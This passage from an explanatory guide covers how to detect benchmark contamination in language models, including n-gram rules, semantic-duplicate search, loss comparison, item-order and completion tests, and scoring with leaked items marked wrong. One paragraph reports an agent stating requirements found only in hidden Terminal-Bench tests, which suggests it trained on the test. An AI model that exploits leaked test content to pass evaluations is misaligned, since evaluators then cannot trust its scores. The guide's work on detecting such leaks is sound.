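2. Choose n, the number of consecutive words or tokens that must match. A small n picks up common phrases, while a large n misses copies with minor edits. An item shorter than n can never match, so short questions need a separate search.
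3. Search for questions, passages and labels separately, and note whether they appear in the same document, since labeled items do the most harm.
4. Set a threshold for how much of an item must match before it counts as overlapping. Try several thresholds, because the number of flagged items can change a lot.
5. Read a sample of the matching documents to see whether they contain the test item or just a shared quotation. Read some of the items without matches too, and look for paraphrases of them.
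6. Compare the model's scores on clean and overlapping items. If possible, run the same comparison on a model that didn't train on this corpus, since the overlapping items may simply be easier.

The choices in steps 2 and 4 matter a great deal. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for any shared run of 13 words. Jiang and colleagues describe two later rules. For PaLM, Google counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared somewhere in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta counted a token as contaminated if it was part of a matching run of more than 10 tokens, and calculated the share of such tokens in each item.

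Suppose a test item has 40 words, each a single token. It contains 33 different 8-grams, one starting at each of the first 33 words. The table shows how the three rules would treat three kinds of partial or complete copy.

| Rule | Whole item copied | One run of 15 words copied | Whole item copied, every tenth word changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: any shared 13-gram | flagged | flagged | clean |
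| PaLM: at least 70% of 8-grams | flagged (100%) | clean (24%) | clean (24%) |
| Llama 2: share of tokens in long matches | 100% | 38% | 0% |

The GPT-3 rule can flag a text because of a single shared quotation. PaLM's rule ignores such quotations but misses a copy in which only four words have been changed. Llama 2's rule gives a percentage rather than a verdict, so an evaluator can see how scores vary with the amount of overlap. It still misses the edited copy because the longest unchanged run is nine words. With the eight-token runs that Meta used for Llama 3, the same copy would show 90% overlap.

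### A worked example: HRM-Text and DROP

HRM-Text is an extreme case because Sapient Intelligence pre-trained the one-billion-parameter model entirely on instruction data, using 40 billion unique tokens of requests and responses. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that it scored 82.2% on the DROP reading-comprehension test, compared with 71.5% for the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

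To check for contamination, they used a version of Meta's token-based test. They searched the corpus for runs of 13 tokens that also occur in the benchmark questions, and calculated what share of each question's tokens was in a match. They then sorted the questions into four overlapping groups and calculated a statistic for each:

Z = (X̄ − μ) / σ

Here X̄ is the group's average score, μ is the average expected for a random group of the same size, and σ is the standard deviation of such averages. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination raised the score only if the absolute value of Z is greater than 2 in all four groups.

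| Group | Share of tokens matched | Questions | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | under 20% | 5,904 | 81.1 | −2.53 |
| Not clean | 20% or more | 3,632 | 84.2 | 3.23 |
| Not dirty | under 80% | 6,576 | 80.8 | −3.25 |
| Dirty | 80% or more | 2,960 | 85.5 | 4.85 |

DROP meets the condition, but the condition is less strict than it looks. "Clean" and "not clean" divide the same questions in two, so if one part scores above average, the other must score below it. The same is true of "dirty" and "not dirty". This was also the only significant result in 32 tests, which covered eight benchmarks with two models and two values of n, but a Z of 4.85 is far too large to be chance, even across that many tests.

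The apparent effect on the overall score is small. The model averaged 82.3 on all questions, 1.2 points above its score on the clean group. It scored 4.4 points higher on the dirty questions, which make up 31% of the test, than on the clean ones. The remaining 672 questions had between 20% and 80% of their tokens matched. The model's score on them works out at about 78%, lower than on the clean group, so scores don't rise steadily with overlap.

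The team found no significant effect with n = 20, but this is only partly reassuring because exact copies of short questions would move into the clean group. A question of 13 to 19 tokens can match completely when n is 13 but can't match at all when n is 20. Wang and colleagues also describe matching only the questions. A copied question in a corpus of requests and responses probably came with an answer, but someone would have to read the matching documents to know whether it was DROP's answer.

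A bigger concern is task exposure, which the test can't detect. HRM-Text's training data includes Flan, the collection in which the Olmo 3 team found DROP's training examples. Wang and colleagues used at most 5,000 documents per Flan task, but that would still give the model a lot of practice with DROP. The score of 81.1% on clean questions probably measures performance on held-out items from a dataset the model had trained on, though they take it as a sign of "strong baseline generalization".

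This also makes the comparison with Olmo 3 unfair, because its developers removed DROP from their copy of Flan, which lowered their own score. Some of HRM-Text's 11-point lead may come from the Olmo team's more careful filtering. An evaluator could report the 81.1% score with a note about Flan, but should not use DROP to rank the two models.

### False matches and hidden copies

Templates can hide test items from an n-gram search. Suppose an inference dataset contains the sentence "The orchestra cancelled Friday's concert because the hall had flooded" and asks whether it implies "There was no concert on Friday". The two sentences total 16 words. If a template puts "Based on that, is it true that" between them, the longest run of words shared with the original is the 10-word first sentence, and all three rules would treat the item as clean. The whole item is still in the training data, probably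 with its label. Searching for each sentence separately, with a smaller n, would find it.

Shared source passages cause the opposite error. Reading tests such as SQuAD take their passages from Wikipedia, which is in almost every pre-training corpus, so a long passage produces many matches even if the model has never seen the question or its answer. When Jiang and colleagues applied Llama 2's method to SQuAD, they had to set very high thresholds to get groups in roughly the same proportions as Meta's. Even the "clean" items had an average of 67% of their tokens in a match.

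Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the documents that these rules flag affect the model's scores. They removed flagged documents from the training corpus and pre-trained a small GPT-2 model again, with filter settings that cut from about 3% to more than 20% of the tokens. If the rules had been finding leaked items that helped the model, scores should have dropped as the filters removed more text, but there was no consistent pattern. In some cases the model performed about as well as the original after the filters had removed more than 30% of the tokens.

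They conclude that the rules often flag documents that aren't contaminated. PaLM's rule would have removed so few documents that they left it out of the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that the rules produce false matches, but weaker evidence on whether they miss copies, because the model scored close to chance on two of the four benchmarks and removing leaked items could hardly have lowered those scores.

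Another of their tests shows how comparing clean and overlapping items can fail. They took the GPT-2 model they had deliberately trained on every SQuAD test item, including prompts and answers, and sorted the items by Llama 2's method. The table gives the scores, measured by word overlap with the right answer.

| Group | Model without added test items | Model trained on all test items |
|---|---|---|
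| Clean | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Not clean | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| Not dirty | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| Dirty | 9.2 | 10.2 |

The contaminated model did better in every group, but it scored lower on the dirty items than on the "not dirty" ones. An auditor who had only this model would see no sign of contamination. The groups were based on overlap with the original corpus, but the leak was in the added text and affected every group. The same thing would happen in a real audit if the search couldn't match the form of the leaked items. Those items would be in both the clean and the overlapping group, and comparing the two would cancel out most of their effect.

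### Searching for semantic duplicates

A semantic duplicate is a training item that matches a test item in content but not in wording. Spiesberger and colleagues call two items duplicates if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data of Olmo 3 contains such a function with different variable names and a different method. An n-gram search would find almost no overlap between the two.

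To find these duplicates, the team used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured the similarity of a test item a and a training item b by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The team embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, which took about two days on eight high-end graphics processors. For each test item and each of five training datasets, they selected 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts. A language model then classified each candidate as a duplicate of the test item or not, and a stronger model rechecked those classified as duplicates.

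The second stage is necessary because similarity alone doesn't reliably identify duplicates. Almost no pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, but only between 60% and 85% of pairs above 0.8 were.

They searched for duplicates of four benchmarks. All the MBPP exercises had at least one duplicate, and so did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. They found none for MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems, and only a few for ZebraLogic, apart from the exact copies in the reinforcement-learning data.

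A statistic like "at least one duplicate" depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If a judge checked 100 candidates for each test item and wrongly accepted 1% of non-duplicates, 63% of test items would have at least one false duplicate. The team checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labeled by hand. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, depending on the category, and missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

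The MBPP result holds despite this objection, because the judge accepted about 40% of the closest candidates, far more than errors could explain. The CodeForces figure is less certain, although the second judge should have removed many of the errors. The team found duplicates for 28% of the CodeForces problems when it checked only the closest match to each.

The meaning of the 100% figure for MBPP is also open to debate. The exercises are simple, and any large collection of code will include functions that flatten lists. The definition also counts harder training tasks whose solution includes the answer to the test task. Many of these duplicates are ordinary programming practice, so the figure reflects how common the exercises are as much as it reflects careless filtering.

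Spiesberger and colleagues then applied the decontamination rules from several model reports to the duplicate pairs they had found. The table shows the share of pairs each rule would remove.

| Rule | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4: shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
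| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These low percentages don't mean that the rules are useless, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data and the remaining duplicates were mostly ones that such filters miss. But the results show that a developer can honestly report having decontaminated a corpus and still leave in many items from which a model can learn the answers.

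### The effect of semantic duplicates on scores

The team repeated their fine-tuning experiments on half of each benchmark, with semantic duplicates in place of exact copies. For MuSR, training on new stories generated from the same logic raised scores from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, as much as exact copies did. For MBPP, new solutions to the same exercises raised the score from 46.4% to 55.1% on the half used for training and to 53.6% on the other half. The score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model may have learned something about programming in general. Rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles helped little or not at all, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score from 36.9% to about 28%.

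These experiments used a high concentration of duplicates. To estimate a natural concentration, the team used their finding that about 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to a given MBPP exercise were duplicates of it, which is about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 problems. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates scored higher on the other 125 problems than those trained only on ordinary examples, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

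These gains are large, but calling the models' exposure to duplicates "natural" is generous. The rate comes from beginner programming exercises, whereas the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, and the models saw each one ten times. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from a drop in the comparison model's score, from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The experiment shows that a modest number of reworded items can raise scores on items the model hasn't seen, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical benchmark score comes from such items in pre-training.

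The 1% sample of the pre-training data also limits what the search could rule out. An item that occurs once in the full corpus has a 1% chance of being in a random sample of that size, and it would need about 300 copies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Finding nothing in a small sample can therefore rule out widespread copying but not a single leaked file. For benchmark items, it is better to search the decay-phase data in full, since it is much smaller than the rest of the corpus and more likely to contain instruction data.

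### Public search tools

Evaluators can search some open corpora with existing tools instead of building their own index. Infini-gram, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, counts exact matches of any length in several open corpora. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, takes a response from one of the institute's Olmo models and finds long passages that also occur word for word in the model's training data. Both are convenient for checking a suspicious question or answer, but they miss paraphrases because they match exact text.

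Fewer tools exist for finding semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues published their code and called for a small open model that scores whether two items are duplicates. As a first step, they trained two classifiers on their judge's decisions. On new pairs, the classifiers found 89% of the duplicates for MBPP and 84% for CodeForces, and about 97% of the pairs they flagged were duplicates by the judge's standard. Each classifier covers only one benchmark, so an evaluator using a different benchmark would have to label examples and train a new one.

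## Testing a model whose corpus is closed

An evaluator who can't search a model's training data can still look for traces of it in the model. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, so a test item that the model predicts unusually well, or can write out from memory, may have been in the corpus. But a good model also predicts much text it never trained on, so every method needs something to compare the test items with to judge what is unusual. A poor comparison can cause both false alarms and missed leaks.

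### Comparing losses

After a billion tokens of exercises transformed their own model's GSM8K score, Wei and colleagues on the Skywork team wanted to know how many other developers trained on such data. They used three sets of problems: GSM8K's test split, its training split, and a reference set of new problems that GPT-4 wrote in imitation of GSM8K. They joined each problem to its solution, computed each model's average loss per token on the three sets, and subtracted:

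Δ1 = test loss − reference loss

Δ2 = test loss − training-split loss

A model that trained on none of the three sets should predict all three about equally well, so both differences should be close to zero. A clearly negative Δ1 means the model predicts the real test better than the imitations, which suggests that test items leaked. A large positive Δ2 means it predicts the training split better than the test, which suggests that it trained on the training split. The table gives five of the 14 models.

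| Model | Training split | Test | Reference | Δ1 | Δ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.36 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.12 | −0.03 | +0.37 |
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 | −0.11 | +0.61 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 | −0.51 | +0.39 |

For Qwen-14B, Δ2 is 1.03 − 0.42 = 0.61. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the model gave the correct next token about 1.8 times (e^0.61) as much probability on the training split as on the test split. It almost certainly trained on the training split or close copies of it. Its Δ1 is 1.03 − 1.14 = −0.11, or about 12% more probability per token on the test split than on the reference set. Leaked test items could explain this difference, but so could style, since the same people wrote GSM8K's training and test problems and training on one set would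 help a model predict the other.

Aquila2-34B, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has about the same Δ2 as Baichuan2-13B (0.78 − 0.39 = 0.39), but its Δ1 is 0.78 − 1.29 = −0.51. This means it assigns two-thirds more probability per token to the test than to the imitations. Familiarity with the style can hardly explain a gap that large, so the model had probably trained on both splits. Δ2 would not have revealed the training on the test split, because training equally often on both splits lowers both losses together and keeps Δ2 near zero.

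BAAI confirmed the leak in a notice on the page for the chat version, *AquilaChat2 34B*. According to the notice, the pre-training data included all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. They were in a mathematical dataset of more than two million examples, recommended by a team that BAAI had often worked with. That team had removed duplicates and checked quality but had not searched for the GSM8K test. By mid-November 2023, BAAI had put the same notice on the page for the base model, the version that the Skywork team tested.

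Loss comparison can't detect task exposure that lowers all three losses equally. In the Skywork-13B row, both differences are close to zero, but the losses are all around 1.0, compared with about 1.4 for LLaMA-13B. The exercises in Skywork-13B's second training stage presumably made all three sets easier to predict. A low loss on its own isn't evidence of exposure, though, since a stronger model also has a lower loss.

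### The trouble with machine-written references

Δ1 is only meaningful if the imitations are as predictable as the real problems, and GPT-4's apparently weren't. In the Skywork results, the six models with no gap between the training and test splits have a Δ1 between +0.02 and +0.05, so their loss is slightly lower on the imitations. This is expected, because language models tend to choose likely words. The bias raises Δ1, which hides small leaks, and a model trained on a lot of GPT-4 text would have an even lower reference loss. If the imitations instead have clumsy wording or unusual solutions, the reference loss rises and a clean model looks contaminated.

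Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2 Technical Report*, repeated the comparison, again with GPT-4 imitations. Six models appear in both reports.

| Model | Δ1, Skywork | Δ1, InternLM2 | Δ2, Skywork | Δ2, InternLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | −0.03 | +0.13 | +0.43 | +0.55 |
| Baichuan2-7B | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| LLaMA2-13B | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
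| Baichuan2-13B | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.37 | +0.37 |
| Qwen-14B | −0.11 | −0.12 | +0.61 | +0.65 |

Δ2 leads to the same conclusion about every model, but Δ1 is less stable. For Qwen-7B it moved by 0.16, which is more than Qwen-14B's entire Δ1. The reference set may not be the only cause. The two teams also got different losses for Qwen-7B on the official test (1.07 and 1.33), so they must have prepared the text or run the model differently. Whatever the cause, an evaluator shouldn't draw strong conclusions from a Δ1 of about 0.1. Aquila2-34B's Δ1 of −0.51 is much larger in magnitude.

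The InternLM2 results allow a before-and-after comparison, because the team released each model both as a "Base" version and after further training on data chosen to build particular abilities. The further training raised Δ2 from −0.02 to 0.34 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from −0.01 to 0.35 for the 20-billion one, so it very likely included GSM8K's training split or something close to it. It also lowered Δ1, from 0.09 to 0.02 for the smaller model and from 0.08 to 0.04 for the larger. If the added data contained no test items, these drops show how much familiarity with the style can lower Δ1, and they make Qwen-14B's Δ1 of −0.11 look less suspicious.

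One remedy is to compute Δ1 for several models that can't have trained on the benchmark, such as models that predate it, and use their values as the baseline instead of zero. Repeating the test with a second reference set from a different writer also helps.

### The order of the items

A benchmark is usually published as a file, often with its items in an arbitrary order. A model that trained on the whole file may have learned which item follows which, and so assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, which a model that never trained on the file should not do. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) builds a statistical test on this difference.

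The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the dataset. The test also assumes that the dataset is exchangeable, meaning that every order of its items was equally likely when its creators made the file. If both are true, the published order is just one random order among many, and its probability under the model should be nothing special. The evaluator joins the items into one long text in the published order and computes its log probability, then does the same for m random shuffles. If k of the shuffles turn out more probable than the published order, the p-value is

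p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model assigns none of 99 shuffles a higher probability than the published order, p is 1/100. Under the null hypothesis, a result this extreme has a 1% chance of occurring. This false-positive rate holds however good the model is. Every shuffle contains the same items, so their difficulty doesn't affect the comparison, and the evaluator needs no reference set.

Very small p-values would take an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version. It divides the file into r consecutive pieces, called shards, and shuffles the items only within each one. For shard i it computes

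sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

A t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero. The guarantee for this version is asymptotic, so the false-positive rate approaches the stated level as the data grows but may be slightly off in a small test.

To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 20 billion tokens, most of them from Wikipedia, and inserted ten test sets of 500 to 1,533 items. The test missed all three sets inserted once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48, and detected all seven inserted ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, it first detected some sets at two copies and was reasonably reliable at about four.

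Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy. With about 30 tests, a standard correction for multiple testing would put the cutoff at about 0.0016, so the result is borderline, and they treat it that way.

Exchangeability is hard to confirm. If a file puts similar questions next to each other, any competent model will assign a higher probability to the published order, whether or not it trained on the file. MMLU has 57 files, one per subject, and the test flagged 14 of them for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical papers. Neither model can have trained on those files, so Oren and colleagues excluded them. Running the test on such control models is a good precaution with any benchmark.

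*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of language models across many languages, later applied the test with a stricter cutoff of 0.001. It reports contamination in the tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, on datasets that include XQuAD, a translated set of reading questions. XQuAD has several questions about each passage, so its examples may not be exchangeable if the file keeps those questions together. But if file order were the whole explanation, the test would probably have flagged the Gemma base model too, and it did not.

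The item-order test needs the log probability of a text that the evaluator supplies. Anyone who has a model's weights can compute this, but many commercial services don't provide it. The test also detects a leak only if the model trained on many items in their published order. When a developer turns a benchmark into instruction data, each item normally becomes a separate document, and shuffling the corpus scatters these documents. The model then trains on every question and label without seeing the published order, so the test is weakest against the kind of leak that instruction data is most likely to cause.

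### Completing an item from its beginning

A completion test gives the model the first part of a test item and checks whether it can produce the rest. It needs only the model's output, so it also works where log probabilities aren't available.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, tested 31 models in this way on GSM8K and MATH. They joined each question to its solution, cut the text at five points, and recorded how often the model produced exactly the next five tokens. Since some text is easy to guess, they had ChatGPT reword each benchmark three times and measured accuracy on the reworded versions too. The relative drop is

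δ = (accuracy on original − accuracy on reworded) / accuracy on original

In Xu and colleagues' example, a model predicts 38.47% of the five-token pieces in the original training split and 21.52% in the reworded one, so δ is 16.95 / 38.47, or 44%. Machine rewording can bias this number, so they compute δ for both the training and test splits and subtract the test value from the training value. This cancels out a bias common to both splits, but it also cancels out a leak common to both. By this measure, about half of the models may have trained on the benchmarks' training data.

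They also counted the items on which a model got all five pieces right. Qwen-1.8B got all five right on 223 GSM8K training items, 67 MATH training items and 25 MATH test items, out of samples of 3,000. A clean model that got each piece right 21.5% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only one or two items in 3,000. The pieces aren't independent, because some solutions are more predictable than others, but 223 is hard to explain unless the model trained on the items.

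This exact-match count failed on Aquila2-34B, the model with the confirmed leak. GSM8K's file puts four number signs before each final answer, but the model wrote "The answer is" there every time. It had evidently trained on a reformatted copy, so it got the pieces that included the marker wrong. Loss comparison detected the leak because it doesn't require an exact match. Templates change formatting in the same way, so an evaluator looking for leaked instruction data should try several formats or use a looser measure of similarity.

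Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used longer completions. They gave models the first 60% of a math problem and counted how often the model wrote the remaining 40% word for word. In the table, MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of the MATH test, AMC and AIME are American competitions, and the last two tests are newer than the models.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
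|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two controls make this strong evidence. The Qwen models could not complete the newer problems, so their success on MATH-500 doesn't come from a general ability to guess how math problems end. Llama 3.1 8B rarely completed the MATH-500 problems, so their endings aren't simply obvious. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer to the full problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it did for 53.6% of MATH-500 problems but only 2% of LiveMathBench problems. A model can't normally solve a problem when 40% of it is missing, so Qwen must have recalled the rest. They found similar results for the newer Qwen3 models.

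A model can sometimes complete a problem it has never seen if the prompt contains most of the text, because short endings are easier to guess. When Wu and colleagues supplied the first 80% of each problem, all three models completed 4% or 5% of the LiveMathBench problems exactly, although none can have trained on them. With only the first 40%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems.

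These results also help explain why reinforcement learning with random rewards raised some Qwen scores. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then trained the model on arithmetic problems that a program had just generated. On those problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in ways besides being new, so this experiment alone can't establish the explanation, but it is consistent with the completion results.

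### Letting the model keep writing

The beginning of a test item always helps the model complete the rest. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, avoided this by giving the model no part of the item they were looking for. After a base model answers the question in a few-shot prompt, it usually continues in the same format and writes another question and answer. Evaluators normally cut this text off, but Qin and colleagues let the models continue up to a length limit and compared the extra text with the rest of the test set, excluding the current question and the solved examples in the prompt.

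The study, from November 2026, covers 20 benchmarks and four recent base models, from Baidu (ERNIE), DeepSeek, Tencent (Hy3) and Xiaomi (MiMo). The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases or equivalent answers. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program didn't count. For GSM8K, the final number was enough for the answer. The table gives the share of test items that leaked for seven of the benchmarks, including OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science.

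| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

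The evidence that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base trained on test data is about as direct as it can be without access to the corpus. After one OpenBookQA question, the model wrote 15 more in the order of the test file, and 14 of them matched completely. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a HumanEval problem. Because the items came out in file order, the model probably trained on whole test files rather than scattered items.

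The WinoGrande figures don't show leakage, because the benchmark's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, changing "easier" to "harder" changes which of two surgeons the sentence is about. A model that has one sentence in its prompt can write the other without having trained on it. Qin and colleagues noticed that all four models reproduced nearly the same share of WinoGrande, including the two with few leaks elsewhere, and they don't count these matches as evidence of leakage. Something similar may explain part of the 2% to 3% of DROP that all four models reproduced, since many DROP questions are about the same passage.

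The strict rule also misses leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval with more thorough tests, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% counted as leaked because the solutions had to match too. The zeros for MATH-500 may also be misleading. Its 500 problems come from a test set of 5,000, so a model that had memorized the full file in order would usually continue with a problem outside the subset. Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data was clean.

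The method works best on base models, since a tuned model normally stops after its answer. For tuned agents, Qin's team instead repeated another group's test. They gave agents tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which checks each solution against hidden tests, and looked for cases where the agent stated a requirement found only in those tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this in 9 of 63 tasks and its predecessor in one. Some of these requirements may be guessable. For example, one task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed the permitted range of each voice, which it could have learned from a music textbook. The cases were also judged automatically, which adds uncertainty, so they are weaker evidence than a recited test file.

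### Scoring with the leaked items marked wrong

To measure how much of each score depends on leaked items, Qin and colleagues also marked every leaked item wrong in the models' ordinary benchmark results, keeping the total number of items the same. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first to last among the four models. MiMo fell from 80.01 to 75.03, Hy3 from 79.86 to 78.55, and DeepSeek from 77.95 to 76.48.

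The Anti-Hack score is easy to misread as an estimate of what the model would score without the leak. GSM8K shows why it isn't one. ERNIE's ordinary score is 91.21 and its Anti-Hack score is 17.21. Since 80.1% of the items leaked, the highest possible Anti-Hack score is 19.9, even for a model that can solve every problem without having seen it. The published figures are enough to separate the two groups of items:

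score on items not shown to have leaked = 17.21 / 19.9 ≈ 86%

score on leaked items = (91.21 − 17.21) / 80.1 ≈ 92%

The model therefore did well on the problems it did not recite. The gap of about 6 points is 2.7 times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance, but it is far smaller than the fall from 91 to 17 suggests.

The 86% isn't the true clean score either. It may be too high, because a model that recites four-fifths of a file probably trained on the rest of it too, and the length limit and strict matching rule would have hidden some leaks. Training on the leaked items may also have improved the model's answers to the others, as happened with MuSR. But 86% could be too low as an estimate for the whole test if short, simple problems are easier both to recite and to solve, which would leave the harder ones in the unleaked group. An evaluator could check whether the unleaked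 problems are harder by scoring a model with few leaks, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, on the same two groups.

The same calculation for other benchmarks shows that the effect of a leak varies greatly.

| Benchmark (ERNIE) | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Score on leaked items | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.21 | 17.21 | 92% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.60 | 14.20 | 99% | 97% |
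| GPQA | 59.15 | 32.81 | 76% | 50% |
| HumanEval | 100.00 | 3.66 | 100% | 100% (six problems) |

On GPQA, ERNIE scored 26 points higher on the leaked questions than on the rest. Its 50% on the rest is about the same as the other three models' ordinary scores (47.5% to 50.9%), so its lead on this benchmark may come entirely from recall. Leaked answers help most where a model would otherwise often be wrong, so even a nearly complete leak can't raise the score much on an easy test like OpenBookQA. The HumanEval figures are almost useless as a measure of ability, since only six problems remain.

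The change in ranking also depends on the rule that leaked items count as wrong. Dividing each of ERNIE's Anti-Hack scores by the share of items not shown to have leaked gives an average of about 84, still the highest of the four. That figure is probably too generous, since it treats nearly all of HumanEval+ as clean. But marking leaked items wrong is certainly harsh, because a model with a large leak will rank last however able it is. The averages also include the WinoGrande false alarm, which accounts for about a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss. The Anti-Hack score gives developers a reason to filter their data, but it doesn't measure ability. It is better understood as the part of a score that doesn't rely on items with a proven leak.

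### How far to trust a negative result

Many other detectors exist, and most give each test item a suspicion score based on its token probabilities. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten of them. They fine-tuned models on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, along with worked solutions, and checked whether the detectors could tell those questions from the rest. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unseen one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

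With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the better detectors that need no extra data averaged about 73%. The best detector overall averaged 89%, but it assumes access to data like the model's training data, which an outsider usually lacks. In a second experiment, the leak came at the very end of training, in models that were already good at reasoning, and almost all the detectors did little better than chance. The models had become more confident on the unseen half as well, so the leaked and unseen halves looked alike. Later training can also weaken the signals of an earlier leak.

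With an AUROC of 73%, most of the items flagged as seen in training can be false positives. Suppose that a model trained on 100 of a test's 1,000 items and that the suspicion scores of the seen and unseen items follow bell curves of the same width. A cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of the unseen items would flag 45 unseen items and about 22 seen ones, so two-thirds of the flagged items would be unseen. With an AUROC of 89%, a cutoff with the same false positive rate would flag about 54 of the 100 seen items. Weak signals are more useful when averaged over a whole dataset, as in loss comparison, but then the evaluator again needs comparable items that the model can't have trained on.

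The weight of a negative result depends on how often the detector catches real leaks. Suppose 60 of 200 models were trained on a test set, and a detector catches half of these and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Then 30 contaminated models and 133 clean ones pass, so a model that passes still has an 18% chance of being contaminated, down from 30%. If the detector catches 90% of the leaks, the chance falls to 4%. If it flags contaminated models no more often than clean ones, as seems to be roughly true of the item-order test when the corpus contains a single copy of the test set, the chance stays at 30%.

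The catch rate also depends on the form of the leak, so evaluators should first try a method on a model with a known leak of the kind they suspect. Oren and colleagues released their deliberately contaminated models, which are suitable when the suspected leak is a test file copied in order. Aquila2-34B is a good check for reformatted items. If a method misses a known leak, a negative result on another model doesn't rule out the same kind of leak.

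Combining methods with different weaknesses also helps. A negative item-order test makes it unlikely that the model trained on ten or more copies of the file in its published order, and an auditor can then compare losses to look for items that someone has shuffled or reformatted. Neither method would reveal that a model had trained on a million similar questions, because such training improves its predictions for both real and imitation items.

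## Testing again on new or altered items

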